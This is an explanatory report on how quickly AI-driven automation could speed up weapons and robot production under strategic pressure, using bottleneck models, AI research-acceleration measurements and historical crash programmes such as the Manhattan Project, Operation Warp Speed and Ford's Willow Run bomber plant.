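# How fast AI-driven automation of production and deployment could scale under strategic pressure

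## The question, the measures and the state of automation

Industrial mobilisation means redirecting an economy's factories, workers and materials to an urgent national purpose. In the Second World War, American car plants switched to making military vehicles, and since 2022 the war in Ukraine has put similar demands on makers of shells and drones. With advances in AI and robotics, machines might take over some, and perhaps one day all, of the designing, building and operating that people did in earlier build-ups. How much time that would save depends mostly on which step was limiting the pace.

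### From idea to use

A new weapon, vehicle or robot goes through five stages before it is useful. In development, engineers design it, build prototypes and test them. The maker then needs factory capacity, either from greenfield construction (a new factory on an empty site) or from conversion (refitting a plant that used to make something else). Next, suppliers have to deliver parts and materials. Output then grows as the factory works up to its planned rate. The last stage is adoption, the routine use of the product, which can trail delivery by years, for example when an army has ten thousand drones in its depots but only two hundred trained operators.

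The slowest stage limits the speed of the whole, though not always in the same way. Until the first unit reaches a user, the limit is total elapsed time, and the durations of stages that must follow one another add up. In a hypothetical project, development takes 24 months, building the factory 12, bringing up output 6 and training users 12, for a total of 54 months. An AI system that halved development time would save 12 months, or about 22 per cent of the total. Eliminating development time entirely would still leave 30 months. Starting on the factory a year before the design is final would also save 12 months without new technology, but at the risk of building the wrong factory.

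Once production is under way the stages run side by side, and the sum gives way to a minimum:

$$\text{yearly output} = \min\left(\text{factory capacity},\ \frac{\text{supply of part A}}{\text{number of A per unit}},\ \frac{\text{supply of part B}}{\text{number of B per unit}},\ \dots\right)$$

Production is limited by whichever input is sufficient for the fewest finished units. Denain and Rivière (2026) calculate this limit for humanoid robots in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI. Their reference design needs six planetary gearboxes, a type of precision reducer (the part between a robot's motor and its joint that trades speed for turning force). The world's suppliers make about 3 million of these gearboxes a year, which is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids. If reducers of every type were unlimited, the supply of torque sensors would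 still limit output to 1.25 million humanoids a year, and automating assembly alone could not raise either limit.

### The forms of strategic pressure

Strategic pressure is urgency that comes from war, expected war, national emergency, or rivalry between states or between AI developers. Each can produce a demand shock, which is a sudden, large and lasting rise in orders. They differ in what they allow a government or a firm to do in response.

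War gives the strongest push to production, because a government at war can order entire industries to change what they make and will buy whatever the factories produce. Denain and Rivière point out that wartime output is a precedent for decline as well as growth, since production grew enormously for years and then dropped sharply as soon as demand disappeared.

When a country prepares for war, it sets budgets and makes plans while the civilian economy carries on. In the early Cold War, American military planners wanted to know how fast industry could remobilise against the Soviet Union. Binder (2026) recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that they adopted the economist Wassily Leontief's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. With such a table, a planner can trace an order for aircraft back to the aluminium it requires and the electricity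 needed to make that aluminium.

In a national emergency such as a pandemic, governments may spend freely and clear obstacles for a particular product even though there is no enemy. State rivalry in peacetime is slower and steadier. The Chinese government made robotics central to its industrial system in the Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030, according to *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body.

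Commercial rivalry can create strategic pressure without government involvement. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down. Two months later, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), outside reviewers found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence because, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said, the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. A firm in this position can outbid other customers for a gearbox, but it has no power to order the gearbox maker to stop serving them.

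### Doubling times and annual multipliers

Two measures make build-ups of very different size comparable. The annual multiplier is this year's output divided by last year's, so a multiplier of 1.25 means growth of 25 per cent. The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth. If output multiplies by *m* every year, then after *t* years it has multiplied by *m* to the power *t*. Setting that equal to 2, solving for *t* and converting years to months gives the doubling time *T*:

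$$T = 12 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln m}$$

| Annual multiplier | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 87 |
| 1.25 | 37 |
| 1.5 | 21 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 2.8 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 |

Denain and Rivière put the multiplier for American fighter aircraft at 1.25 before the wartime surge in demand and 2.8 after it, which means the doubling time fell from about 37 months to about 8.

The same acceleration can look small or large depending on the measure. When the annual growth factor rises from 1.25 to 2.8, it increases 2.2-fold, which is how Denain and Rivière express the acceleration, while the doubling time falls from 37 months to 8, a more than fourfold reduction. Both figures are correct, but a reader who takes "2.2 times faster" to refer to the doubling time will greatly underestimate how far it fell. Such a high growth factor is also temporary, since ten years at 2.8 would multiply output nearly 30,000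 times. And it is not very informative when output starts very low, because going from a few hundred units to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million.

Yearly output also differs from the stock in use. Industrial robots, for example, are mostly fixed arms in car and electronics plants. Factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025, up 11 per cent, while the number in operation rose 9 per cent to 5 million, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026. The stock therefore grew by roughly 410,000, so something like 190,000 of the new robots replaced retired ones. If factories had installed twice as many robots that year, with the same number of retirements, the stock would have grown by about 22 per cent. The gap between output and stock can be worse for munitions, because an army may fire shells faster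 than factories replace them.

### What AI can do at the end of 2026

AI-driven automation has gone furthest in software and in AI research. The most detailed outside assessment of its effect on AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the report as finding that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed most of the gain to the use of AI, chiefly as an assistant to human researchers.

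The estimate is uncertain, partly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found informative. METR's range for the true speed-up, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is 1.3-fold to threefold. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up from the newest internal model at around twelvefold. METR gave those answers very little weight, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the same amount. The gap between the employees' twelvefold figure, if it is accurate, and the roughly twofold figure for the organisation illustrates the five-stage chain on a small scale.

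The measurements in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 are closer to everyday work. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share that agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) completed without help rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success ranged by type of work from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

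AI systems are weaker at tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. In the original series, it doubled about every four months. METR extended the series in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers to use. The researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

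In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI on real work falls far short of the benchmark trends, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. His case is strong on the level of ability, because agents at OpenAI still fail at more than half of the tasks that take a person an afternoon. But the same OpenAI figures nearly tripled for the longest tasks in seven months.

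### What robots can do at the end of 2026

Automation of physical work is well behind. The five million industrial robots are fast, strong and precise, but for most of their history they could neither see nor adapt. As Binder notes, engineers therefore had to programme every motion in advance, at great cost. That expense pays off on a line that makes one product for years. Mobile robots have found a market in moving goods. According to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026), almost 250,000 professional service robots were shipped in 2025, and 117,000 of them went into transport and logistics.

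Humanoid robots are the type that might fit into workplaces designed for people, and their factory record is still thin. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes one of the better-documented cases, a Chinese bearing maker, ZhaoFeng Mechanical, where about a dozen humanoids load and move parts. They needed some 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. After a year they had handled over 60,000 parts with a success rate above 98 percent, which is respectable. They are also slow, at 35 to 40 seconds for a loading cycle that takes a skilled worker about 15 and a fixed arm as little as 10. If each part took one cycle, a single skilled worker could have done the whole year's job in about 250 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. City News Service allows at least eight more years before humanoids take on wiring, welding, painting or polishing in car production,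 though it names no forecaster. (Fixed arms already weld and paint car bodies; the difficulty is in doing it with a general-purpose machine.)

Unfamiliar surroundings are harder still. In September 2026 Figure, a Californian robot maker, published a test of its humanoids tidying rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes new to them. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56 per cent of the trials, against 9 per cent for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. The improvement is large, but these are the company's own figures, and a 44 per cent failure rate is too high for a factory.

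Companies have announced plans for more humanoid robots than they currently use. Tesla has started making its Optimus humanoid in California, and Elon Musk told investors that shipments to customers could begin in 2027 (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026). The logistics company GXO plans to take up to 1,000 humanoids from Apptronik over four years, but only if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). The German parts supplier Schaeffler has agreed to a similar scheme for an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 robots by 2032, starting with box handling (TimesLIVE, *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants*, 2026). In April 2026, Denain and Rivière judged that most humanoids could do little useful work and that buyers wanted them mainly for research or marketing. The factory cases since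 then qualify that judgement but do not overturn it.

### Pressure, automation and full automation

Three claims about automation rest on different kinds of evidence: that war made factories faster, that AI will make them faster still, and that robots will build robots and cause explosive growth. Neither of the later claims follows from the one before it.

Pressure has sped up production by human workers in the past. The fighter figures are an example, and Denain and Rivière explicitly assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the build-ups they project. How far the old cases apply to new products remains an open question.

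Whether today's automation adds to that speed has to be measured stage by stage. METR's factor of about two applies to AI model development at one company. It cannot be assumed to apply to a gearbox factory, where the constraint may be machine tools or the time a customer takes to approve a new supplier. Gains of this kind also tend to be finite. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, guesses that AI could raise output about tenfold just by directing human manual workers: a factor of two from better-instructed workers, three from better-run firms and two from office workers who move into manual jobs. Nobody has observed a gain that large. Even so, tenfold growth over ten years is an annual multiplier of 1.26, about the pace of American fighter production before the wartime surge, and it would end once people were working as efficiently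 as they can.

Full automation, in which machines can do every task that production needs, including making more machines, would change the growth rate itself. Today, a country that keeps building factories runs out of people to staff them. If factories could also make the machines that staff them, output could go back into making more of both, and growth would compound. Binder calculates that physical output might then double roughly every year. He uses real data on American industry, but assumes AI that can do the cognitive work people do, and he says current systems are not close to that.

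If machines take over a share *a* of all production labour, and the workers they free can do the remaining tasks, the same workforce can support 1/(1 − *a*) times the output. Automating half the work allows output to double, and automating 95 per cent allows a twentyfold increase. Only full automation removes the limit that the workforce sets on output. Binder therefore worries little about the last few tasks, since an economy that had grown twentyfold would probably have found a way to automate them. For a mobilisation that has to deliver within two or three years, the early part of the curve matters more, where automating a further tenth of the work adds little output.

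## How urgency shortens development

Development is the first stage between idea and use, and it can take a decade for a complicated weapon. A crash programme puts speed ahead of cost. It saves time mostly by having engineers do tasks in parallel instead of in sequence and by committing money before anyone knows what will work, and seldom by making engineers think faster.

### Ways of saving time

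When nobody knows which technical approach will succeed, an urgent programme tries several at once instead of starting with the most promising and turning to the next only if it fails. It therefore pays for some attempts that turn out to have been unnecessary. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, notes that the engineers who developed the American Polaris submarine missile worked on several ways of steering its thrust, and that more than one proved good enough.

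Production can also start before the design is final, an overlap that American defence officials call concurrency. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass, 1988), a study for the US Congressional Budget Office, lists some benefits besides the earlier start: designers and production staff work together, overheads run for fewer years, and a tight schedule discourages expensive changes. But a test may reveal a serious fault once the factory is running. The maker may then have to stop the line, redesign the product and modify the units already built. In the worst case, the programme finishes later than it would have without the overlap.

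A buyer can go further and pay for output before the tests are complete. In the Covid-19 pandemic, vaccine companies started large-scale manufacturing during their clinical trials, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. If a vaccine fails its trial, the doses are worthless. The expected loss is the chance of failure times the cost of the stock, so a government that buys $300 million of doses with a one-in-three chance of failure should expect to lose $100 million. That loss is small compared with the benefit of ending a pandemic some months earlier, but it would be very expensive for an ordinary drug.

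Procurement procedures also take time. *Acquisition in World War II*, by Bokel and Clark, describes how the United States dropped peacetime safeguards one after another. From June 1940 the government could advance a contractor up to 30 per cent of a contract's final cost to buy land and equipment, and could skip competitive bids for certain items. After December 1941 its agencies could sign contracts without advertising them, taking bids or requiring bonds. Because large and novel orders were hard to price in advance, the usual contract reimbursed the maker's costs and added a fee. This gave firms little reason to economise and led to more auditing. The government still banned fees set as a percentage of cost, which would have rewarded waste, and a 1943 law let both sides renegotiate a contract once they knew the actual cost of the work.

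An urgent project may also get first claim on scarce people and materials. GAO reported that during the pandemic, federal agencies required contractors to prioritize supplies for vaccine production. Such an order doesn't create new supplies, so other customers have to wait, and the urgent project's accounts rarely include the cost of that delay.

### The price of a saved month

Economists began to measure these costs around 1960. In *The Weapons Acquisition Process*, Peck and Scherer (1962) drew on case histories of twelve American weapon programmes and seven commercial developments. They observed that programmes further behind schedule tended to have larger cost overruns. Williamson, in a later discussion of defence acquisition, cites another estimate, a correlation of 0.57 between changes in schedule and changes in cost.

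The slow projects were also the expensive ones, but this doesn't rule out a trade-off between time and cost, because a hard project will usually be both late and over budget. The trade-off is about how the cost of a single project changes with its schedule. Nobody develops the same missile twice under controlled conditions, so Scherer used a model to work it out.

His project has *N* possible approaches. Each succeeds with probability *p*, fails with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, costs *M* and takes one period. The chance that at least one works is 1 − *q*<sup>*N*</sup>, whatever the schedule. Suppose the managers spread the approaches evenly over *T* periods and stop at the first success. They go on to another period only if everything so far has failed, so the expected duration *D* and expected cost *C* are:

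$$D = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} q^{\,tN/T} \qquad\qquad C = \frac{NM}{T} \times D$$

If ten independent approaches each have a 20 per cent chance of success, cost $100 million and take a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 per cent, regardless of how many run at the same time.

| Schedule | Expected duration | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| One approach at a time | 4.5 years | $446 million |
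| Two at a time | 2.5 years | $496 million |
| Five at a time | 1.3 years | $664 million |
| All ten at once | 1 year | $1,000 million |

Running two approaches at once instead of one saves about two years for an extra $50 million. Going from two to five saves another 14 months for $168 million. Going from five to ten saves only four more months for $336 million, so it makes sense only if having the product a year earlier is worth about a billion dollars. Few products are worth that much in peacetime, but many are in a war. Scherer reached the same conclusion more generally, that the greater the benefit in each period after success, the more approaches should run at once. He was partly arguing against the belief, then common in military circles, that parallel work is always best.

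The price of faster development also depends on how much risk of failure the buyer will accept. In Scherer's calculations, a buyer who wants a 99 per cent chance of success pays about 4.3 times as much for doing all the work at once as for spreading it over 25 periods, compared with 1.4 times as much for a buyer who accepts a 50 per cent chance.

The model leaves out learning, which favours slower schedules because a team that has watched three approaches fail will probably choose a better fourth. Parallel teams can also learn from each other, and competition may motivate them, but Scherer doubted that this was enough to reverse the result. He pointed out that parallel teams inside one organisation tend to follow the ideas its leaders favour, in which case a buyer who pays for ten approaches gets variations on two or three.

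Measurements on real projects support part of this. In *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) analysed trade-off curves for 29 product innovations and compared each project's actual duration with the most profitable one. They mainly used the elasticity of cost with respect to time, which is the percentage by which cost rises when duration falls by one per cent. In the example above, it rises from about 0.2 at the slow end to 1.4 at the fast end. Their comparison depends on the accuracy of the managers' own estimates. In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, Teece (1977) found downward-sloping curves for twenty projects that set up factories abroad with American technology. Speed cost more when nobody had yet used the technology commercially and when the project was large, and both are usually true of a crash programme for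 a new weapon.

By contrast, *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018), which used a much larger sample of 459 oil and gas projects, estimated that 88 per cent would have cost less if their owners had gone faster, and only 12 per cent would have cost more. The average project would have saved $6.3 million for each month cut. These results are compatible with the earlier ones if the curve of cost against duration is U-shaped. Slow projects incur costs for idle staff and equipment, so shortening them saves money until cost reaches its minimum, after which each further month cut costs more than the last. Scherer had allowed for costs to rise in this way at long durations. The first gains from urgency may therefore be free, at least where the work is mostly construction.

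Learning from experience is harder to speed up. Srikanth, Anand and Stan (2021) found in *The origins of time compression diseconomies* that British fertility clinics that accumulated experience faster had lower success rates, and that this effect was larger at clinics that mainly treated complex cases.

### Three crash programmes

The US Army took over the atomic bomb project, soon known as the Manhattan Project, in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb about 35 months later, on 16 July 1945, after spending roughly $2 billion in then-current dollars. Its leaders didn't know which method would yield enough nuclear explosive, so they built plants for several at once. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium by electromagnetic separation, gaseous diffusion and later thermal diffusion, while reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. Construction at Hanford began within months of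 the first experimental chain reaction in Chicago. The project had such high priority for materials that when copper ran short, the Treasury lent it some 13,000 tonnes of silver for its magnets. In 1944 physicists discovered that the simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium from reactors. A small group was already working on an alternative, implosion, and the Los Alamos laboratory reorganised around it.

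No peacetime American bomb programme exists for comparison, but Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, 69 months later. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew that a bomb was possible, which should have made them faster, but they had far less money and industry behind them. The comparison suggests that war and money together cut the time by about half, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

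Operation Warp Speed, the American government's Covid-19 vaccine programme, began in May 2020. The US regulator authorised the first two vaccines in December, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. No earlier vaccine had taken less than four years, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Assessing Operation Warp Speed* (2020), so the apparent saving is about three years. GAO's early summary, *Operation Warp Speed*, lists a goal of 300 million doses and more than $10 billion in announced support for six vaccine candidates, though the final cost was higher.

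Urgency accounts for only part of the three years saved. Researchers had worked on messenger RNA vaccines for decades, and had learned from work on MERS, an earlier coronavirus, how to stabilise the spike protein that the vaccines imitate. Moderna could therefore design its vaccine within days, and its first volunteer received an injection on 16 March, two months before Warp Speed existed. Urgency shortened the remaining steps. GAO describes how companies combined trial phases or ran them concurrently and made doses in the meantime, while the government spread its risk by backing several vaccine technologies. Pfizer, whose vaccine came first, paid for its own development and took only an advance order from Warp Speed. The pandemic also helped, because a vaccine trial produces results only once enough volunteers have fallen ill, and in the autumn of 2020 that happened quickly. Results for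 a vaccine against a rarer disease would have taken longer, however much money its makers had.

The MRAP, or mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicle, is a heavy armoured truck with a V-shaped hull that deflects blasts from below. Marines in Iraq filed an urgent request for over a thousand in February 2005, but the Pentagon did not place large orders until 2007. It gave contracts to nine companies that January, and in May the defence secretary, Robert Gates, made the vehicle his top procurement priority. By the end of the year more than a thousand were in Iraq, and the Pentagon eventually bought about 27,000 for over $40 billion.

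The trucks went from contract to use in less than a year, far faster than is normal for American weapons, but there was little to develop because southern African armies had used V-shaped hulls since the 1970s. The haste also caused problems. Buying several models at once left mechanics with several sets of spare parts, and the trucks were too heavy for many Afghan roads, so in 2009 the Pentagon ordered a lighter version. The longest delay was the nearly two years between the Marines' request and the first big contracts, and it was caused by slow decision-making rather than engineering.

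### The normal pace, and overlap that went wrong

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) gives the latest figures for ordinary American programmes. Forty-three of the Pentagon's major programmes had reached initial operational capability, meaning that some units had a minimally useful version of the system and could operate it. They had taken an average of 132 months from programme start. Another 17 had not yet reached that stage and expected to need 149 months. GAO expects the delays to grow, partly because several programmes have postponed tests and reviews without changing their delivery dates.

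These averages include submarines, satellites and aircraft carriers, so they are a poor guide to how long a truck or a vaccine takes to develop. They do show how much room there is, in principle, to shorten development. The obvious way to do so is to overlap development with production, as the American government did with the B-1B bomber. It wanted the aircraft quickly to close what it saw as a gap in its defences against the Soviet Union, so it authorised production about three years before development testing was due to end. Several years into production, testers found serious problems, above all in the electronics that were supposed to jam Soviet radars. Glass cites the bomber as an example of late discoveries that force major redesign and raise costs, but says only that the overlap may have caused or worsened the faults. Production of the army's DIVAD anti-aircraft gun also began well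 before tests raised doubts about its effectiveness at long range, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 1985 after buying 146 guns.

Glass also examined whether overlap was related to cost growth and delay in 14 systems from the 1970s. He measured overlap as the share of operational testing that planners had left until after production began. Overlap explained about 14 per cent of the variation in cost growth and only a couple of per cent of the variation in delay. In the four programmes with the most overlap, unit costs rose on average to 288 per cent of the original estimate, against 193 per cent in the five with the least. Most of that difference comes from the Copperhead guided artillery shell, whose unit cost reached 527 per cent of the estimate. Without it, the high-overlap average falls to 208 per cent.

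So overlap does not reliably ruin a programme. These figures don't measure how much time it saves, however, because Glass measured delay against each programme's own plan. If overlap allowed planners to promise a weapon two years earlier and it then arrived a year late, his table would show a one-year delay, even though the army got the weapon a year sooner than it would have without overlap. He suggested that the Pentagon write a second plan without overlap for its most urgent projects, to give later analysts a basis for comparison.

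### The missing failures

Lists of fast projects tend to over-represent successes. Glass's study uses the Polaris submarine, the Minuteman missile and the Pershing I missile as examples because they overlapped development with production and did well. His statistical sample has the same weakness, since it covers only systems that the military eventually produced and deployed, and it does not include DIVAD.

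GAO's average of 132 months has the same bias, because it covers only programmes that finished. In the 2026 assessment, three others reported that the Pentagon had ended them or might soon do so: a light tank after more than seven years, a frigate after more than five, and a control system for navigation satellites after more than 13 years and $7 billion. The frigate also had an unstable design, and GAO had advised the navy to check that the design was complete before starting on the second ship. Counting such cases would make normal development look even worse.

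Measuring how often haste succeeds requires data on every project that started in a hurry. The best recent approximation is a Pentagon fast track called the middle tier of acquisition, which programmes should complete within five years. GAO examined 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, and 18 of them began with immature technologies. In most of these cases, nobody had yet shown a prototype working in realistic conditions. Nine of the programmes that started with several such technologies made limited progress in maturing them. The F-15EX fighter, an updated version of a much older aircraft, entered with mature technology and reached full production within five years.

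The fast track is milder than a wartime crash programme, and its managers could not spend as freely as General Groves did when he ran the Manhattan Project. Still, the MRAP and the Covid-19 vaccines fit the pattern, since they also relied on technology that earlier researchers had worked out. The Manhattan Project is the main exception, and it had two billion dollars and many of the world's best physicists.

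The search for an HIV vaccine shows that urgency can fail when the basic idea is missing. In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped that a vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years, but four decades of research have not produced a licensed one.

Even a successful crash programme may slow down others. The blog Nintil argued in 2019 that the Second World War did not speed up American innovation overall, although federal research spending rose from about 0.13 per cent of national income in 1937 to 0.71 per cent in 1953. Batteries and car engines kept improving at roughly their old rates, and jet engines were in development before the war. This was probably because military projects took scientists and engineers away from civilian ones. Economists disagree about the productivity figures. Alexander Field finds that productivity growth slowed from 3 per cent a year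 before the war to 2 per cent in 1941–48, while Robert Gordon finds a rise from 1.8 to 3.4 per cent. Nintil gives 80 per cent odds that Field is broadly right. A government that needs one particular weapon may still accept a slowdown elsewhere.

### What AI could shorten

In Scherer's terms, an AI system that searches well would raise *p*, the chance that a given approach works, by ruling out bad candidates before anyone builds them. If it doubled *p* from 20 to 40 per cent in the example above, five approaches would give a 92 per cent chance of success, slightly better than ten did before. A crash programme that ran all five at once would cost $500 million instead of $1 billion but still take a year. A patient programme that tried them one by one would cut its expected duration from 4.5 years to 2.3. Better search therefore shortens a patient programme but mainly saves money in a crash programme,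 where running the approaches at once already saves most of the time that search could save.

To get below one year, AI would have to shorten the attempt itself, and how far it could do that depends on what the year is spent on. AI systems could plausibly speed up drawing, calculating, writing software and planning tests a great deal, but not casting a part, flying a prototype through a winter or waiting to see whether a patient falls ill. The design stage of the Covid-19 vaccines was already very short, so making it instantaneous would have saved Moderna only a few days out of eleven months. Its volunteers received their second dose four weeks after the first, and the regulator wanted about two months of safety data after that for at least half of them. Those three months make up most of the time between the start of the final trial in late July and authorisation in December. AI can't make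 antibodies form sooner, though it might help to recruit volunteers faster or choose places where the disease is spreading.

No one has yet found an HIV vaccine design that works, so a better way to search for one could help far more, although each promising candidate would still need years of trials.

In weapons development, the most obvious opportunity is to expand the use of simulation. GAO found that few major programmes had built digital twins (computer models updated with data from the real system) to the standard of leading companies, and that few tested a complete digital prototype in a simulated operational environment. AI could make such models cheaper to build and run many more cases through them. If that uncovered faults before production started, overlapping development and production would be less risky, because the factory would have fewer finished units to modify. But a simulation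 can expose only the faults that its data and assumptions allow for. The B-1B's jammer had to work against Soviet radars that its designers could not take apart and measure, and it would have passed tests in a model built on wrong guesses about those radars.

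## Converting factories and building new ones

Once engineers have a workable design, the manufacturer needs to convert a factory or build one. Getting from the decision to large-scale output usually takes longer than the figure people quote, because they tend to start counting some time after the decision and stop at the first unit.

### What a converted plant keeps

A car factory that switches to making tanks keeps its buildings, power supply, railway sidings and cranes. It also keeps its general-purpose machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which can cut almost any metal part after a change of tooling. Its foundries and forges remain useful if the new parts are similar in size and made of similar metal. Its people may be more valuable than any of this, especially the toolmakers, the production engineers and the buyers who know which supplier can deliver what.

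The most productive machines in a car plant are often the least useful after conversion. A machine that bores all the cylinders of one engine at once can do little else, and the dies that press a car roof can't press an aircraft wing. The plant also needs new gauges, test equipment, and jigs and fixtures (the frames that hold parts in place while workers drill or join them). In December 1940 Walter Reuther, a leader of the American car workers' union, proposed using the industry's spare capacity to make 500 aircraft a day. The companies replied that only 10 to 15 per cent of their machinery was suitable. That estimate proved too low, although the companies reused the machines mostly for engines, guns and vehicles rather than whole aircraft.

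Conversion yields little at first because most of the work has to happen in order. Clearing out the old line ends its output at once. New machine tools then take months to arrive because other converting plants are ordering them too. Engineers install them, make trial parts, scrap many of these and correct the tooling, while workers learn unfamiliar jobs. Because the United States had to make the machine tools first, their output peaked at $1.3 billion in 1942, up from about $200 million in 1939, while aircraft output kept rising until 1944.

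Suppose a plant takes ten months to refit and then needs a year of steady growth to reach its full rate of 10,000 units a month. In its first two years it makes 80,000 units, a third of what it would make at the full rate throughout. If the refit took seven months, the two-year total would be 110,000. Each month saved on the refit adds a month of peak production to that total, so delays before the first unit reduce output by more than they seem to at the time.

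### How Detroit changed over

The American car industry began converting to war production eighteen months before Pearl Harbor, so counting from the attack in December 1941 makes the conversion look faster than it was. In June 1940 William Knudsen, who had just left the presidency of General Motors to organise arms production for the government, asked Chrysler to make tanks. The army signed a contract in August, construction began on farmland north of Detroit in September, and the first trial tank was ready the following April. In December 1942 the plant made nearly 900 tanks. Chrysler ran the plant, but it was newly built rather than converted from car production, as were many of the industry's war plants. The government paid for most of these new plants.

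The existing car plants kept making cars, about 3.8 million in 1941, because customers had money again. They stopped only when the government halted sales of new cars in January 1942 and production in February. The changeover left perhaps 200,000 car workers without work for weeks or months.

Cadillac was among the quickest to change over. It built its last car in early February and its first M5 light tank about 55 days later. The M5 used two engines and an automatic transmission from Cadillac's cars, and Cadillac's engineers had worked on the tank's design in 1941. So the plant kept making its most complicated parts and mainly had to learn how to build the hull and do the final assembly.

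By the end of the war the industry had delivered arms worth about $29 billion, roughly a fifth of the country's total. By its trade association's count, this included 4.1 million engines, 5.9 million guns, 2.8 million tanks and trucks and 27,000 complete aircraft.

An opinion column on the conservative website Townhall credits Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, with the argument that America won the war because planners designed weapons around what its factories could already make. The column contrasts this with today's weapons, which it describes as so complex that only a few specialist shops can build them. The M5 fits this argument well, but the heavy bomber that Ford agreed to build does not.

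### Willow Run

In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited the Consolidated aircraft company in San Diego, which was assembling B-24 bombers more or less by hand. Overnight he sketched a plant to build one bomber an hour. Construction started that April at Willow Run, west of Detroit, and workers were making parts there by the end of the year.

Ford did not finish its first complete bomber at Willow Run until September 1942, and it had finished only 56 by the end of that year. In January 1943 it built about 30, while the plan called for more than 400 a month. The plant reached one bomber an hour in the spring of 1944, three years after construction began. By then the air force had nearly all the heavy bombers it needed, and it soon began to reduce its orders. Willow Run produced 8,685 B-24s in total, including about 1,900 that it shipped as kits for other companies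 to assemble.

Several of the causes had little to do with the building. Consolidated's drawings assumed skilled fitters who could adjust each part by hand, so Ford had to redraw the aircraft for interchangeable parts. Ford cut hard steel dies, which suit a car design that stays the same for a year, but the air force kept asking for changes that made some of them useless. The military eventually agreed to have many of the changes made at separate centres after the aircraft left the line. Labour was also short. The plant stood in open country with hardly any housing nearby, many workers quit after a few weeks, and employment peaked at about 42,000, far below the original plan.

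A relocated Soviet tank plant started production much faster than Ford's bomber plant. As the German army advanced in 1941, Soviet officials moved more than 1,500 large enterprises east by rail. The tank works at Kharkov went to Nizhny Tagil in the Urals, where it took over a railway wagon factory. The last train left Kharkov in mid-October, and the plant assembled its first 25 T-34 tanks in December. Much of the workforce had stayed behind, and conditions were terrible, but the managers had brought machines, part-finished components and several thousand people who had already built the same tank. Ford had a far better building but no experience of making bombers, and it took ten times as long to produce its first one.

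### Checking the growth rates

Denain and Rivière estimate that the war raised the annual multiplier for US fighters from 1.25 to 2.8, and the multiplier for tanks from 2.57 to 4.47 in the United States and from 1.32 to 1.91 in the Soviet Union. The historical figures below allow a check on these estimates. The American figures come from air force and army records. The Soviet ones, which include self-propelled guns, follow the estimates of economic historians such as Mark Harrison.

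| Output | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters | 1,200 | 4,400 | 10,800 | 24,000 | 38,900 |
| US tanks | 330 | 4,050 | 25,000 | 29,500 | 17,600 |
| Soviet tanks | 2,800 | 6,600 | 24,400 | 24,100 | 29,000 |

The estimates are accurate as annual averages. US tank output grew 89-fold from 1940 to 1943, an average of 4.47 times per year, and Soviet tank output grew an average of 1.91 times per year from 1941 to 1943. Both match Denain and Rivière's figures exactly. For US fighters, the average from 1940 to 1943 is 2.7. That may be a little high, because the 1940 number seems to cover only the second half of the year. If the true 1940 total was 50% higher, the average falls to 2.4.

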